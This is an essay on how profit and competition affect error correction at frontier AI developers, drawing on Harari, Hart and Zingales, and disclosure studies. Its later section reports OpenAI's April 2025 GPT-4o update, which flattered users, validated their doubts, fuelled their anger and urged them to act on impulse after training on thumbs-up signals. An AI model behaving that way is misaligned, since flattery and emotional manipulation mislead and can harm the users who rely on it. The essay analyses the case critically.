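# Commercial incentives and self-correction in AI companies

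## What is a self-correcting mechanism?

A self-correcting mechanism is an arrangement by which an institution finds, admits and repairs its own errors. Elections are a familiar example, because voters who regret their choice of government can choose another. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, need vast amounts of capital and compete hard with one another. These pressures may give them an incentive to hide their errors or act on them late.

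The idea's best-known advocate is the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Nexus* (2024), he follows information networks from the Stone Age to AI and asks why humans, who know so much, keep endangering themselves. In old fables, the fault lies with a flawed individual, such as the sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom he cannot stop. Harari thinks these fables are wrong about power, which in his view always comes from cooperation between large numbers of people. If he is right, a wise or well-meaning leader is a poor safeguard, and we should examine the institution instead.

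### Science, scripture and elections

In a Big Think video, Yuval Noah Harari defines a self-correcting mechanism as one that lets a person, an animal or an institution identify and correct its own mistakes without relying on something in the environment to do it. His example is a child learning to walk, who gets some instruction from parents but mostly learns by falling, getting up and trying something else.

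Harari's main contrast is between science and religions that claim infallibility. Believers can reinterpret a sacred text, but they have no procedure for changing it, so the tenth commandment still forbids coveting a neighbour's slaves, wording that presupposes slavery. The US Constitution also permitted slavery, but Americans eventually used its amendment procedure to abolish it. In *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, the technical writer Tom Johnson (2025) quotes the book's explanation that a text opening with "We the People" is openly the work of humans, so humans may revise it. Harari says scientific journals publish only corrections, with each paper fixing a past mistake or filling a gap, as Einstein did with Newton's physics. That description is too generous to the journals, but a scientist can build a career on proving an eminent predecessor wrong.

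Elections are also a self-correcting mechanism, but they need independent courts and a free press to keep them honest. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with Noema magazine, Harari points to Russia and Venezuela, where a government that controls the courts and the media can hold a vote and be sure of winning it. A dictatorship lacks all of these safeguards and also sends all its information to one centre. Harari says the Soviet Union collapsed because officials in Moscow received more information than they could process and no one could correct their mistakes. AI might be able to process that much information, but he says it would still make mistakes, and a centralised system would still have no way to correct them.

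Harari admits that exposing errors in a group's shared story can weaken the group. Any large group needs some truth and some order, and he holds that "order, in most cases, is more important than truth" for keeping people working together. A country that wants an atom bomb must get the physics right, but it must also motivate the miners, builders and farmers who support the physicists, and a shared story does that better than an equation. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), the New York Times podcast host Ezra Klein suggests that liberal societies criticise their own national stories until they lose cohesion. Harari calls this a central problem of liberalism, but he doubts that the alternatives hold people together any better. In the Thirty Years' War, for example, Protestants and Catholics slaughtered each other over small differences in doctrine.

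Companies face a version of this trade-off. Harari counts corporations and brands among the stories that connect strangers, and a company that is frank about its product's faults can unsettle the customers, staff and investors who act on its story.

### From social media to AI

Harari uses social media to connect history to business. Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms gave their recommendation algorithms the goal of increasing engagement, meaning the time users spend on the platform and how much they react and share. Trial and error on an enormous number of users led the algorithms to promote hatred, fear and greed, which hold attention best. Harari accepts that Mark Zuckerberg and others in charge never intended this. The error was in the goal, which also earned money because users who stay longer see more advertisements.

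Myanmar is his most serious example. As Johnson summarises it, Facebook's algorithms amplified outrage because outrage raised engagement, and the company let Myanmar's military use the platform to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in the lead-up to the 2017 genocide. Facebook's parent company, now Meta, later set up an outside Oversight Board to review its decisions on content. Johnson is not persuaded by the example, because it predates the current wave of AI, he cannot tell how far human choices shaped the algorithms, and he thinks it is an outlier.

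His doubt about human choices does little to weaken the argument. Whether an engineer or an algorithm favoured outrage, an engagement count rises when users are furious just as it does when they are delighted, so a company that uses that count to guide its decisions will mistake a serious error for a success. The charge that Myanmar is an outlier is harder to answer. The military did the killing, and a single case cannot establish how often the pursuit of engagement contributes to an atrocity, but it does show that the people harmed by a company's error may be people the company hardly deals with.

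At a Tokyo event in March 2025 (Keio University X Dignity Center, *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*), Harari said that a company should be accountable if it deliberately recommends hateful conspiracy theories to millions of people and profits from it, but that a person who posts a fake video should not necessarily be punished unless it causes harm. In his conversation with Klein, he adds that AI companies have an interest in escaping liability for what their systems do, and accuses them of seeking legal personhood for AI systems for that reason. His evidence for this accusation is thin. He mainly cites social media bots, whose lies almost nobody is currently liable for.

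He also says that when he asks people at leading AI developers why they are in such a hurry, some reply that they would like to slow down but that a more ruthless competitor would then win. This is hearsay from unnamed people, but if it is accurate, a developer could see an error clearly and still carry on.

Harari also distrusts the assurance that companies could switch a dangerous system off. He told Noema that this would work for a small malfunction in one place, but he compares the broader promise to a coal company a century ago offering to pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution if pollution got out of hand. Once hospitals, schools and armies all depend on AI, nobody can shut it down everywhere. Correction therefore has to start early and grow with the technology. Johnson quotes Harari as saying that "as a network becomes more powerful, its self-correcting mechanisms become more vital."

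Harari mainly proposes "living institutions", with the best human talent and access to the best technology, that can spot dangers and react as they arise. He puts little faith in detailed rules written in advance, because nobody can foresee how AI will develop. He would add a few firm prohibitions, including bans on AI systems that pose as humans and on legal personhood for AI. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (October 2026), he advised using existing AI in fields such as medicine and transport but refusing to race towards superintelligence. He doesn't specify in the interviews who would appoint and pay the institutions' staff, or what would oblige a company to let them in.

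### Objections

Real institutions correct themselves slowly. Philosophics' *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a blog essay, grants that self-correction is better than the alternative but argues that Harari overrates its speed, since some of the scientific corrections he cites took decades. The same objection applies to his example of the US Constitution. It has included an amendment procedure since it took effect in 1789, but the amendment that abolished slavery came in 1865, after a civil war.

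Harari can reply that slow correction is still better than none, which is enough for comparing constitutions with scriptures. That reply is less reassuring when applied to AI. He told The Nerve that wrong decisions could put the world in the hands of "something else" within a very short time. His definition sets no time limit on correction, but a mechanism that works in principle is no use if the damage becomes permanent first.

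Philosophics also objects that the word "error" presupposes a truth that people can find and agree on. The recent release of GPT-5 illustrates the difficulty. Many users complained about the model's cooler conversational manner, and OpenAI brought the warmth back in version 5.1. Johnson counts this as self-correction, but Klein and Harari describe a warm and flattering manner as a technique for making people attached to a product, so they might well consider the change a fault.

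Many errors do not raise this puzzle. If a developer publishes a false statement about its model, skips a test it promised to run, or leaves customers' data exposed, it can be judged by its own commitments. Where people disagree about values, it is useful to ask who gets to decide and how others can reopen the decision. Elections and constitutional amendments are procedures for making and reopening such decisions, and they do not require voters to agree on the truth beforehand. The objection therefore applies more to Harari's language than to his examples.

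Johnson makes the more practical objection that the software industry already corrects itself. In agile development, a team releases a new version every couple of weeks, collects feedback from users and adjusts. Klein makes a broader claim, describing markets as fast, impersonal mechanisms of self-correction, and wonders whether AI could add to their power. Both have a point, because a company that ignores its users tends to lose them. But users report the faults that they notice and mind, so this feedback misses someone who suffers because of a post that other people enjoyed. Harari answers Klein with the example of collateralised debt obligations, complicated securities built out of loans. Hardly anyone understood them, and they made billions for a few years before the system crashed, so the market did correct the error, but through a financial crisis.

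The remaining objection is to the people and institutions that do the correcting. Electe's newsletter essay *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* calls the US Food and Drug Administration a monument to delay and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. It adds that Harari praises distributed power but always ends up asking credentialed institutions to determine what is true for a public he does not trust. Philosophics likewise reads Harari as relying on oversight by an "anointed few", and says that he largely overlooks money, power and self-interest.

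Harari partly answers this. His account of Russia and Venezuela implies that no single watchdog is safe and that courts, press and voters have to check one another. If a regulator is captured, another institution has to expose it. At Keio he also defended elites as unavoidable and asked universities to produce ones that use their power for the good of society. That relies on individual character, which the opening of *Nexus* argues against doing. The complaint about money is the strongest of these. Harari identifies two motives, engagement and avoiding liability, but he does not explain in detail how profit comes to steer a company whose employees mostly mean well. Economists explain this with the theory of amoral drift, the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure.

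### Four steps of correction

Harari's definition includes both "identify" and "correct", and a great deal can go wrong between identifying an error and correcting it. It helps to divide the process into four steps, though Harari does not: someone detects the error, the news reaches people who can act, those people have the authority to act, and they use that authority.

Shareholders own a company through shares, which usually carry votes and a claim on its profits. They usually elect the board, the group of directors who oversee management and can normally dismiss the chief executive. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that some AI companies have adopted, directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of affected people and a stated public benefit. An audit checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria. Internal auditors work for the company but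 report to the board instead of to management, while external auditors come from an outside body.

| Step | Inside an AI company | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the error | Testers who probe a model; staff who see it fail; internal auditors | Customers, researchers, journalists, external auditors |
| Passing on the news | Staff tell managers and executives; internal auditors tell the board | Customers complain; the press publishes; whistleblowers approach regulators |
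| Having authority | Executives can delay or withdraw a model; the board can replace the chief executive | Courts can award damages; regulators can impose the penalties that the law provides |
| Using it | Executives and directors accept the cost in money, time or reputation | Judges and officials act; customers take their business elsewhere |

Suppose that a tester finds, a week before launch, that a new model gives usable help with a dangerous task. The company has detected the problem but may still fail to correct it. The tester's manager may decide that the finding is too uncertain to pass on, so the executives launch in good faith. The finding may instead reach the safety team, which can advise but cannot stop a launch. Or it may reach the chief executive, who can stop the launch but decides that a month's delay would cost too much. The public sees the same result each time, a faulty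 model on sale, but the remedies differ. A confidential reporting line might have helped in the first case but not in the third, because the chief executive already knew about the problem.

Because every step has to succeed, moderate weaknesses compound. If each of the four steps worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the company would correct 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of its errors, or about 41 percent. The numbers are invented, but an institution can miss most of its mistakes in this way without a serious defect at any step. A second route to correction would help. If outsiders also had a 41 percent chance of catching and correcting each error, and their failures were unrelated to the company's, the combined rate would rise to about 65 percent.

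Under Harari's strict definition, a company corrects itself only when the correction comes from inside it, because he excludes reliance on the environment. A court that orders a developer to pay for the harm it caused corrects the developer from outside. The same order is self-correction for the country as a whole, and Harari's own examples of courts and a free press work at that level. A country can therefore have sound self-correcting mechanisms even if its companies have weak ones, at least for errors that outsiders can see and that leave time for repair.

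Outsiders often cannot see an AI company's errors. Customers and journalists can try a model once it is on sale, but the company holds its internal test results, its training records and the models it has not released. Internal and external correction are therefore far from independent, because an executive who hides a test result from the board usually keeps it from the regulator and the press as well.

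## Why might profit weaken self-correction, and when might it help?

In theory, a company that cares only about money still has good reason to make safe products. Customers who can tell safe products from dangerous ones will pay more for the safe ones, and a company that sells a dangerous product loses its reputation and attracts lawsuits and regulators. For this to work, buyers must know how safe the product is, and the company must bear the cost of the harm it does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) accepts this account but doubts that AI companies meet those conditions. The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, concluded that the usual incentives exist in AI but are weaker than in other industries.

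### How commercial pressure interferes

The most obvious problem is that a product can harm people who didn't buy it. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not affect the company's profit. Faulty brakes, for example, endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. Askell and colleagues give the example of AI software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. If the software is biased, the defendant suffers, but the customer is the court system.

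An externality mainly damages the last of the four steps of correction, the use of authority, because executives who know about the harm and could stop it gain nothing by doing so. It also weakens detection, because companies listen for complaints from customers, and the people harmed, such as defendants, aren't customers.

To measure how often harms of this kind reach company records, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings in which companies must warn US investors of important risks. For 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, the company had disclosed that type of risk by its next filing. For social harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power, the figure was 2 percent. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had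 already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or afterwards.

These filings exist to inform investors, so an omission suggests that the harm was unlikely to cost the company much. It does not prove that the company hid the harm or that its managers were unaware of it. The share of incidents missing from companies' filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but disclosure of social harms barely improved, with 96 percent still missing since 2024. The figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not file with the US regulator.

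Competition also discourages delay. A developer that holds back a model for another month of testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), companies tend to underinvest in safety in markets with strong competition, high fixed costs, low costs for each extra customer, and products that become more useful as more people use them. The AI market has these features, although the 2025 report found no direct studies of safety spending in it.

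Askell and colleagues describe how this can become a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals see their chances of winning fall, and they cut theirs too. In the extreme case, the companies take so much risk that winning is barely worth anything. Such a race weakens detection, because testing takes time, and the use of authority, because postponing a launch costs more. The race requires a real advantage in being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better by copying the leader's research. They argue that drug companies, which also value speed, do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces have made safety failures expensive in that industry, so speed is most dangerous when companies do not pay for their own accidents.

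Developers also know things that nobody outside can check, such as what data they used, which safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. This private knowledge weakens the second step, passing on the news, when the news would have to leave the company. Suppose that admitting a fault today would cost $20 million in lost sales, while exposure later would cost $80 million. An executive who cares only about money will keep quiet if the chance of exposure is below one in four. A heavier penalty for concealment would lower that threshold, but it would deter little if discovery is very unlikely.

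Finally, companies base decisions on what they can measure. Their accounts show the revenue lost to a month's delay but not the accidents that were avoided. In every year that goes well, testing can look like pure cost to the executives who set budgets, which weakens detection. When they decide on a launch, a manager who wants to postpone it has to weigh a guess about averted harm against a precise sales forecast, which makes authority harder to use. Investors may make the same comparison. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, a 2026 news report, raises the concern that analysts could judge Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, even if Anthropic had made the right call.

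### Amoral drift

A company can give in to these pressures even if most of its owners would rather it didn't. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this amoral drift in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They assume that shareholders have ethical concerns as well as financial ones, but feel responsible for a harm only if their own decision causes it, and only in proportion to the share of the company they own.

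Imagine a company with 1,000 shareholders who hold equal stakes. It is worth $100 million if it runs cleanly and $110 million if it runs dirty, but running dirty does $30 million of harm to outsiders. Society does better if the company runs cleanly, because the dirty company's value minus the harm is only $80 million.

First, let the shareholders vote. Going dirty would make each stake worth $10,000 more. Each shareholder also feels responsible for a thousandth of the harm, which is $30,000. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if their own vote will decide the matter, since that is the only case in which it counts. A shareholder who cares about harm to others as much as about her own money therefore votes clean. She could care a good deal less and still do so. If λ is the weight she gives to harm to others, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight, she votes clean whenever

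λ > (110 − 100) / 30 = 1/3.

Now suppose there is no vote, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $106,000 for each stake. He announces that if he wins more than half of the shares, he will force out everyone who refused, paying them the old price of $100,000. If his bid succeeds, a shareholder who sold is $6,000 better off than one who refused. If it fails, she can keep his $106,000 and buy back an identical stake for $100,000. Selling gains her $6,000 either way. Her chance of deciding the outcome is perhaps 1 in 1,000, so she counts her $30,000 of felt harm as only $30, and she sells. The others reason the same way. The bidder runs the company dirty and makes $4 million, although all 1,000 shareholders would have voted against him.

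The exact odds hardly matter, because she would sell unless her chance of being decisive were above one in five. A rescuer is also unlikely to reverse the change, because anyone who bought the dirty company for $110 million and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100 million.

The result depends on how people think about responsibility. Someone who followed Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only as she could want everyone to act would weigh the full $30,000 against the $6,000 and refuse to sell. Hart and Zingales agree that such people would make harmful takeovers much harder, but think few real investors behave this way. They cite an experiment in which 10 to 25 percent of households did not answer the doorbell after a warning that a fundraiser might visit. People sometimes avoid a choice so they don't have to feel bad about it. An executive who would rather not order a test that might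 reveal a problem may be doing something similar, though the experiment did not study companies.

A bigger limitation, which Hart and Zingales acknowledge, is that takeovers of this sort are "a thing of the past" in the United States. Court rulings in Delaware make it very hard for a bidder to force shareholders who rejected its offer to sell at a much lower price. Many boards also have poison pills, which make a hostile purchase ruinously expensive and in effect require the bidder to win a vote first. The example therefore explains the logic of drift better than it describes a current threat to any AI company.

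Hart and Zingales say the law does not require directors and fund managers to maximise the share price, though many believe it does. Martin Shkreli appealed to such a duty when he was criticised for raising the price of a medicine fifty-fold at Turing, the drug company he ran. He could have left the price alone with little fear of a shareholder lawsuit. A board that believes in this duty has the authority to correct a harmful practice but persuades itself not to. However, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) reports that shareholders now sometimes push companies towards actions that may lower their market value.

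The 2017 paper also argues that competition can reduce what shareholders lose by behaving well, contrary to the common view that it drives out good behaviour. Suppose that a company can make a million units at $6 each if it is dirty or $8 each if it is clean. When the market price is $10, staying clean costs its shareholders $2 million. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean company would do better to close than to sell at a loss, and its shareholders give up only the $1 million they would have made by going dirty.

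This is little reassurance if the company has one large rival that is already dirty. The rival takes the company's customers and may do more damage than the company would have done. Hart and Zingales do not settle whether it is acceptable to "do bad things yourself if others would do them anyway". The developers who told Harari they would like to slow down but feared a more ruthless competitor faced the same question.

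### Employees and suppliers with shares

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual corporate structures partly to protect their boards from profit-seeking shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that the danger comes instead from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in the company's future profits.

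An employee who earns only a salary usually wants a stable employer, because she gains nothing if a risky bet succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. Owning shares reverses this preference, particularly for AI engineers, who can easily find another job. These employees also have more power than an ordinary investor, because the company cannot operate without them. Young companies rarely have enough cash to match what these employees could earn elsewhere, so they pay them in shares.

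Employees of AI companies can hold shares worth large sums. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press put Anthropic's value at $965 billion when the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. A hypothetical engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000 if a cautious decision cut her company's value by 5 percent, so she might hesitate before reporting a fault that could delay a launch.

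Cloud companies are in a similar position. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and supplies its computing power, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Google and Amazon have invested large sums in Anthropic. Such a supplier can gain from the AI company's growth through its investment and its own share price, and it can threaten to withdraw computing power the company needs every day.

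This pressure damages the third step, having authority, because a board may have a formal power that it can't use in practice. The main evidence is OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, in which staff and Microsoft helped to bring back Sam Altman after the board dismissed him as chief executive. The *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* chapter acknowledges that its account of their motives is speculative. Employees may have been loyal to Altman or thought the board was wrong. Askell and colleagues note that employees at technology companies have shown they care about the social effects of what they build. An engineer whom the company can't replace could use her leverage to demand caution. There is good evidence that scarce employees and suppliers have power over a board, but weaker evidence that their shares determine how they use it.

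One remedy would be to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted could set itself an easy test. These schemes also typically run for three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Another idea is to pay people in cash instead of shares, using money raised from a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps its social promises, though few investors are likely to want such a bond.

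### Market forces that favour correction

Commercial pressure can also make a company find and fix its faults. The evidence is clearest for reputation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied companies that had published false accounts. When the truth came out, part of the fall in a company's value reversed the earlier exaggeration. Excluding that part, the loss from damaged reputation was still more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. A sensible board aware of this would want strong internal checks on its accounts.

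Pollution seems to bring little reputational penalty, unlike false accounting. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs, which left almost no loss to attribute to reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty. The likely reason is that false accounts cheat investors and lenders, who can refuse to deal with the company again or demand better terms, while pollution often harms people who do no business with the company, such as those living beside a polluted river.

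Even a company that worries about its reputation may repair only its image. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified 21,932 press releases from companies that had committed serious environmental, labour or consumer safety violations. The companies did more to build their reputations after the violations were exposed, but these efforts typically did not benefit the people they had harmed.

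Companies do act quickly when AI failures embarrass them. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of real failures of language models, lists damage to the reputation of the company using the model in almost 90 percent of cases. In about a fifth of those cases the damage was severe, and the company often took the system offline, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay. The 90 percent figure is probably too high for AI failures in general, because failures that stay secret don't damage reputations and are hard to include in such a review.

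Business customers provide steadier pressure. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, and then it bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies choose how much to spend on further safety training and finally compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

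c = a + b / N^β.

Here N is the amount of safety-training data used for the agency's chatbot, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training. The term b sets how much accidents cost, and β sets how fast that cost falls with more data. If β were 0.5, for example, four times as much data would halve the accident cost.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because an agency with lower costs takes business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because it shares the gains from its safety work with the agencies when they bargain over fees. Both results are theoretical, and the model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. It counts harm to outsiders only if an agency is fined or loses reputation as a result.

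Investors also have some reason to care. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026) warns that a failure could hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation or lost trust among business customers. It also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases, so the same shareholders may push for both stronger safeguards and faster releases. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, observes that large technology companies increasingly promote safety as a selling point. That helps only if buyers can tell whether a model is as safe as advertised.

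Liability makes developers pay for some harms, and insurers could charge careful developers less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay damages in the ordinary way, though victims may struggle to prove what caused a harm when several AI systems interact to produce it.

The need to recruit can also give companies a commercial reason to correct themselves. Even the economist Milton Friedman, in his attack on corporate social responsibility, *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), accepts that good works can help a company attract desirable employees. AI researchers are scarce enough for this to matter, and a developer that hides dangerous faults may lose those who object.

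Rivals and short sellers can make concealment harder. A rival can win customers by publicising a competitor's fault. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, so she profits if she exposes a problem that other investors have missed. In the earlier example, they might raise the chance of exposure above one in four, and the executive would then do better to admit the fault. Short sellers need publicly traded shares, so a stock market listing has one advantage for self-correction. But they have little reason to expose a harm that costs the company nothing, because news of it seldom lowers the share price.

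### Friedman's case for the law

Friedman does not think managers should make up for what the market misses. He argues that an executive who spends company money on a social goal, beyond what the law requires or what serves the company, is taxing shareholders, customers or employees without having been elected. The executive may be good at running a company without knowing how to cure inflation or how large a sacrifice to impose. If he tries anyway, shareholders may dismiss him, and customers and employees may leave for less scrupulous competitors. Friedman thus described much of amoral drift in 1970, but he considered it a virtue of competition. He wanted governments to make the rules and companies to pursue profit within them "without deception or fraud".

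Friedman's rule is stricter than its reputation suggests, because a developer that lies to its customers about a known fault breaks it. But a developer whose product lawfully harms outsiders has few duties under the rule beyond respecting an "ethical custom" that he does not spell out.

Hart and Zingales reply that Friedman's division of labour works only if someone else can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. It works for charity, because shareholders can give away their own dividends. Their counterexample is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder who worries about mass shootings probably achieves less by donating her profits to gun control than the store would by not selling the magazines. Releasing a dangerous AI model seems closer to selling the magazines than to giving to charity.

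Friedman's answer also needs a government that can keep up with AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years, and that policymakers lack much of the information that developers hold. When managers leave externalities to the law, lawmakers may not yet know that those externalities exist.

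### Which errors the market corrects

Market forces work best when a harm is visible, quick and traceable to one company. Car crashes usually meet all three conditions. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, which often involved its driver-assistance features. After a crash in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Even in this industry, Allmendinger and colleagues attribute corrections to outside pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

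Victims also need some way to make the company pay. A person who loses money to a deepfake advertisement on Facebook soon finds out and knows where she saw it, but US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Company filings did not cover 42 percent of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. Making a company pay for disinformation is even harder, because the disinformation may do a little damage to each of millions of people, none of whom has much of a claim.

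A harm can meet every condition and still be too small to matter to a very large company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident makes little difference to investors in companies of that size. A $100 million loss is about 0.01 percent of the value of a $965 billion company.

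Catastrophes have the opposite problem, since the harm may far exceed the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. Spending $1 billion to remove the risk would therefore be a waste of money for its shareholders. The company would face market penalties only after the accident. Askell and colleagues warn that relying on accidents to learn about safety leaves the public exposed when the first serious failure may be irreversible.

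## How have AI companies handled their own errors?

In April 2025, OpenAI made a visible, easily traced error, the kind markets correct best, and reversed it within days. Its record is much worse on internal errors that customers could not complain about.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, staff could tell from early use that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

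The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked useful, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

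OpenAI had a chance to catch this. The model did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines discouraged flattery. It launched the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

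The news therefore reached people who could have stopped the launch, but they didn't. Commercial incentives may have contributed, since the A/B test measured approval and usage, which are close to what a company selling subscriptions wants to increase. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This resembles Harari's account of social media, in which the goal itself was wrong.

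However, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone knew of the harm and launched anyway, or rushed to beat a rival. The newsletter Interconnects offers a more innocent explanation. Models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and a developer checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, so overruling them all on a feeling seems risky. A nonprofit relying on the same signals could have made the same mistake. The case is good evidence that companies trust what they can measure, but weaker evidence that they put profit first.

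OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each launch and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and had said too little about the changes in its release notes. The new rule gives testers more influence, but OpenAI still decides whether their doubts are serious enough to block a launch.

### Changes to safety commitments

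A developer can also decide how to handle a danger before it appears. Many do this in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Such a promise is meant to settle the decision before the company has a finished model and expected sales that give it a reason not to pause.

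Anthropic dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the protections planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

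Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, also attributed the revision of its safety rule to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies rarely acknowledge this pressure so openly, which makes the revision the clearest case of competition changing a safety rule.

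Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix lists what Anthropic will still do, depending on its rivals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it believes it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that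 Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

If Anthropic is level with a careless rival, neither promise to delay applies, because it has no lead and its competitors do not all have strong protections. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so. It would lose the most customers by pausing in this situation. Anthropic also judges for itself which scenario it is in, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

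There is a reasonable defence of the change. Anthropic admitted the problem before reaching the higher levels of protection, when it could have kept the old pledge on paper and defined those levels so loosely that it would always comply. It also added new duties, including a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and outside review of these reports in some circumstances. Because Anthropic publishes a log of every change, one could say it is correcting itself as a country does when it amends its constitution through a published procedure. But an amendment to the US Constitution needs the agreement of many separate legislatures, while no outsider has to agree to a change in Anthropic's policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects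 most of the board.

According to the log, Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules. In October 2024, it doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks in question. Both reasons are plausible, but a company under pressure would also find reasons to loosen a rule just as it took effect. However, in April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

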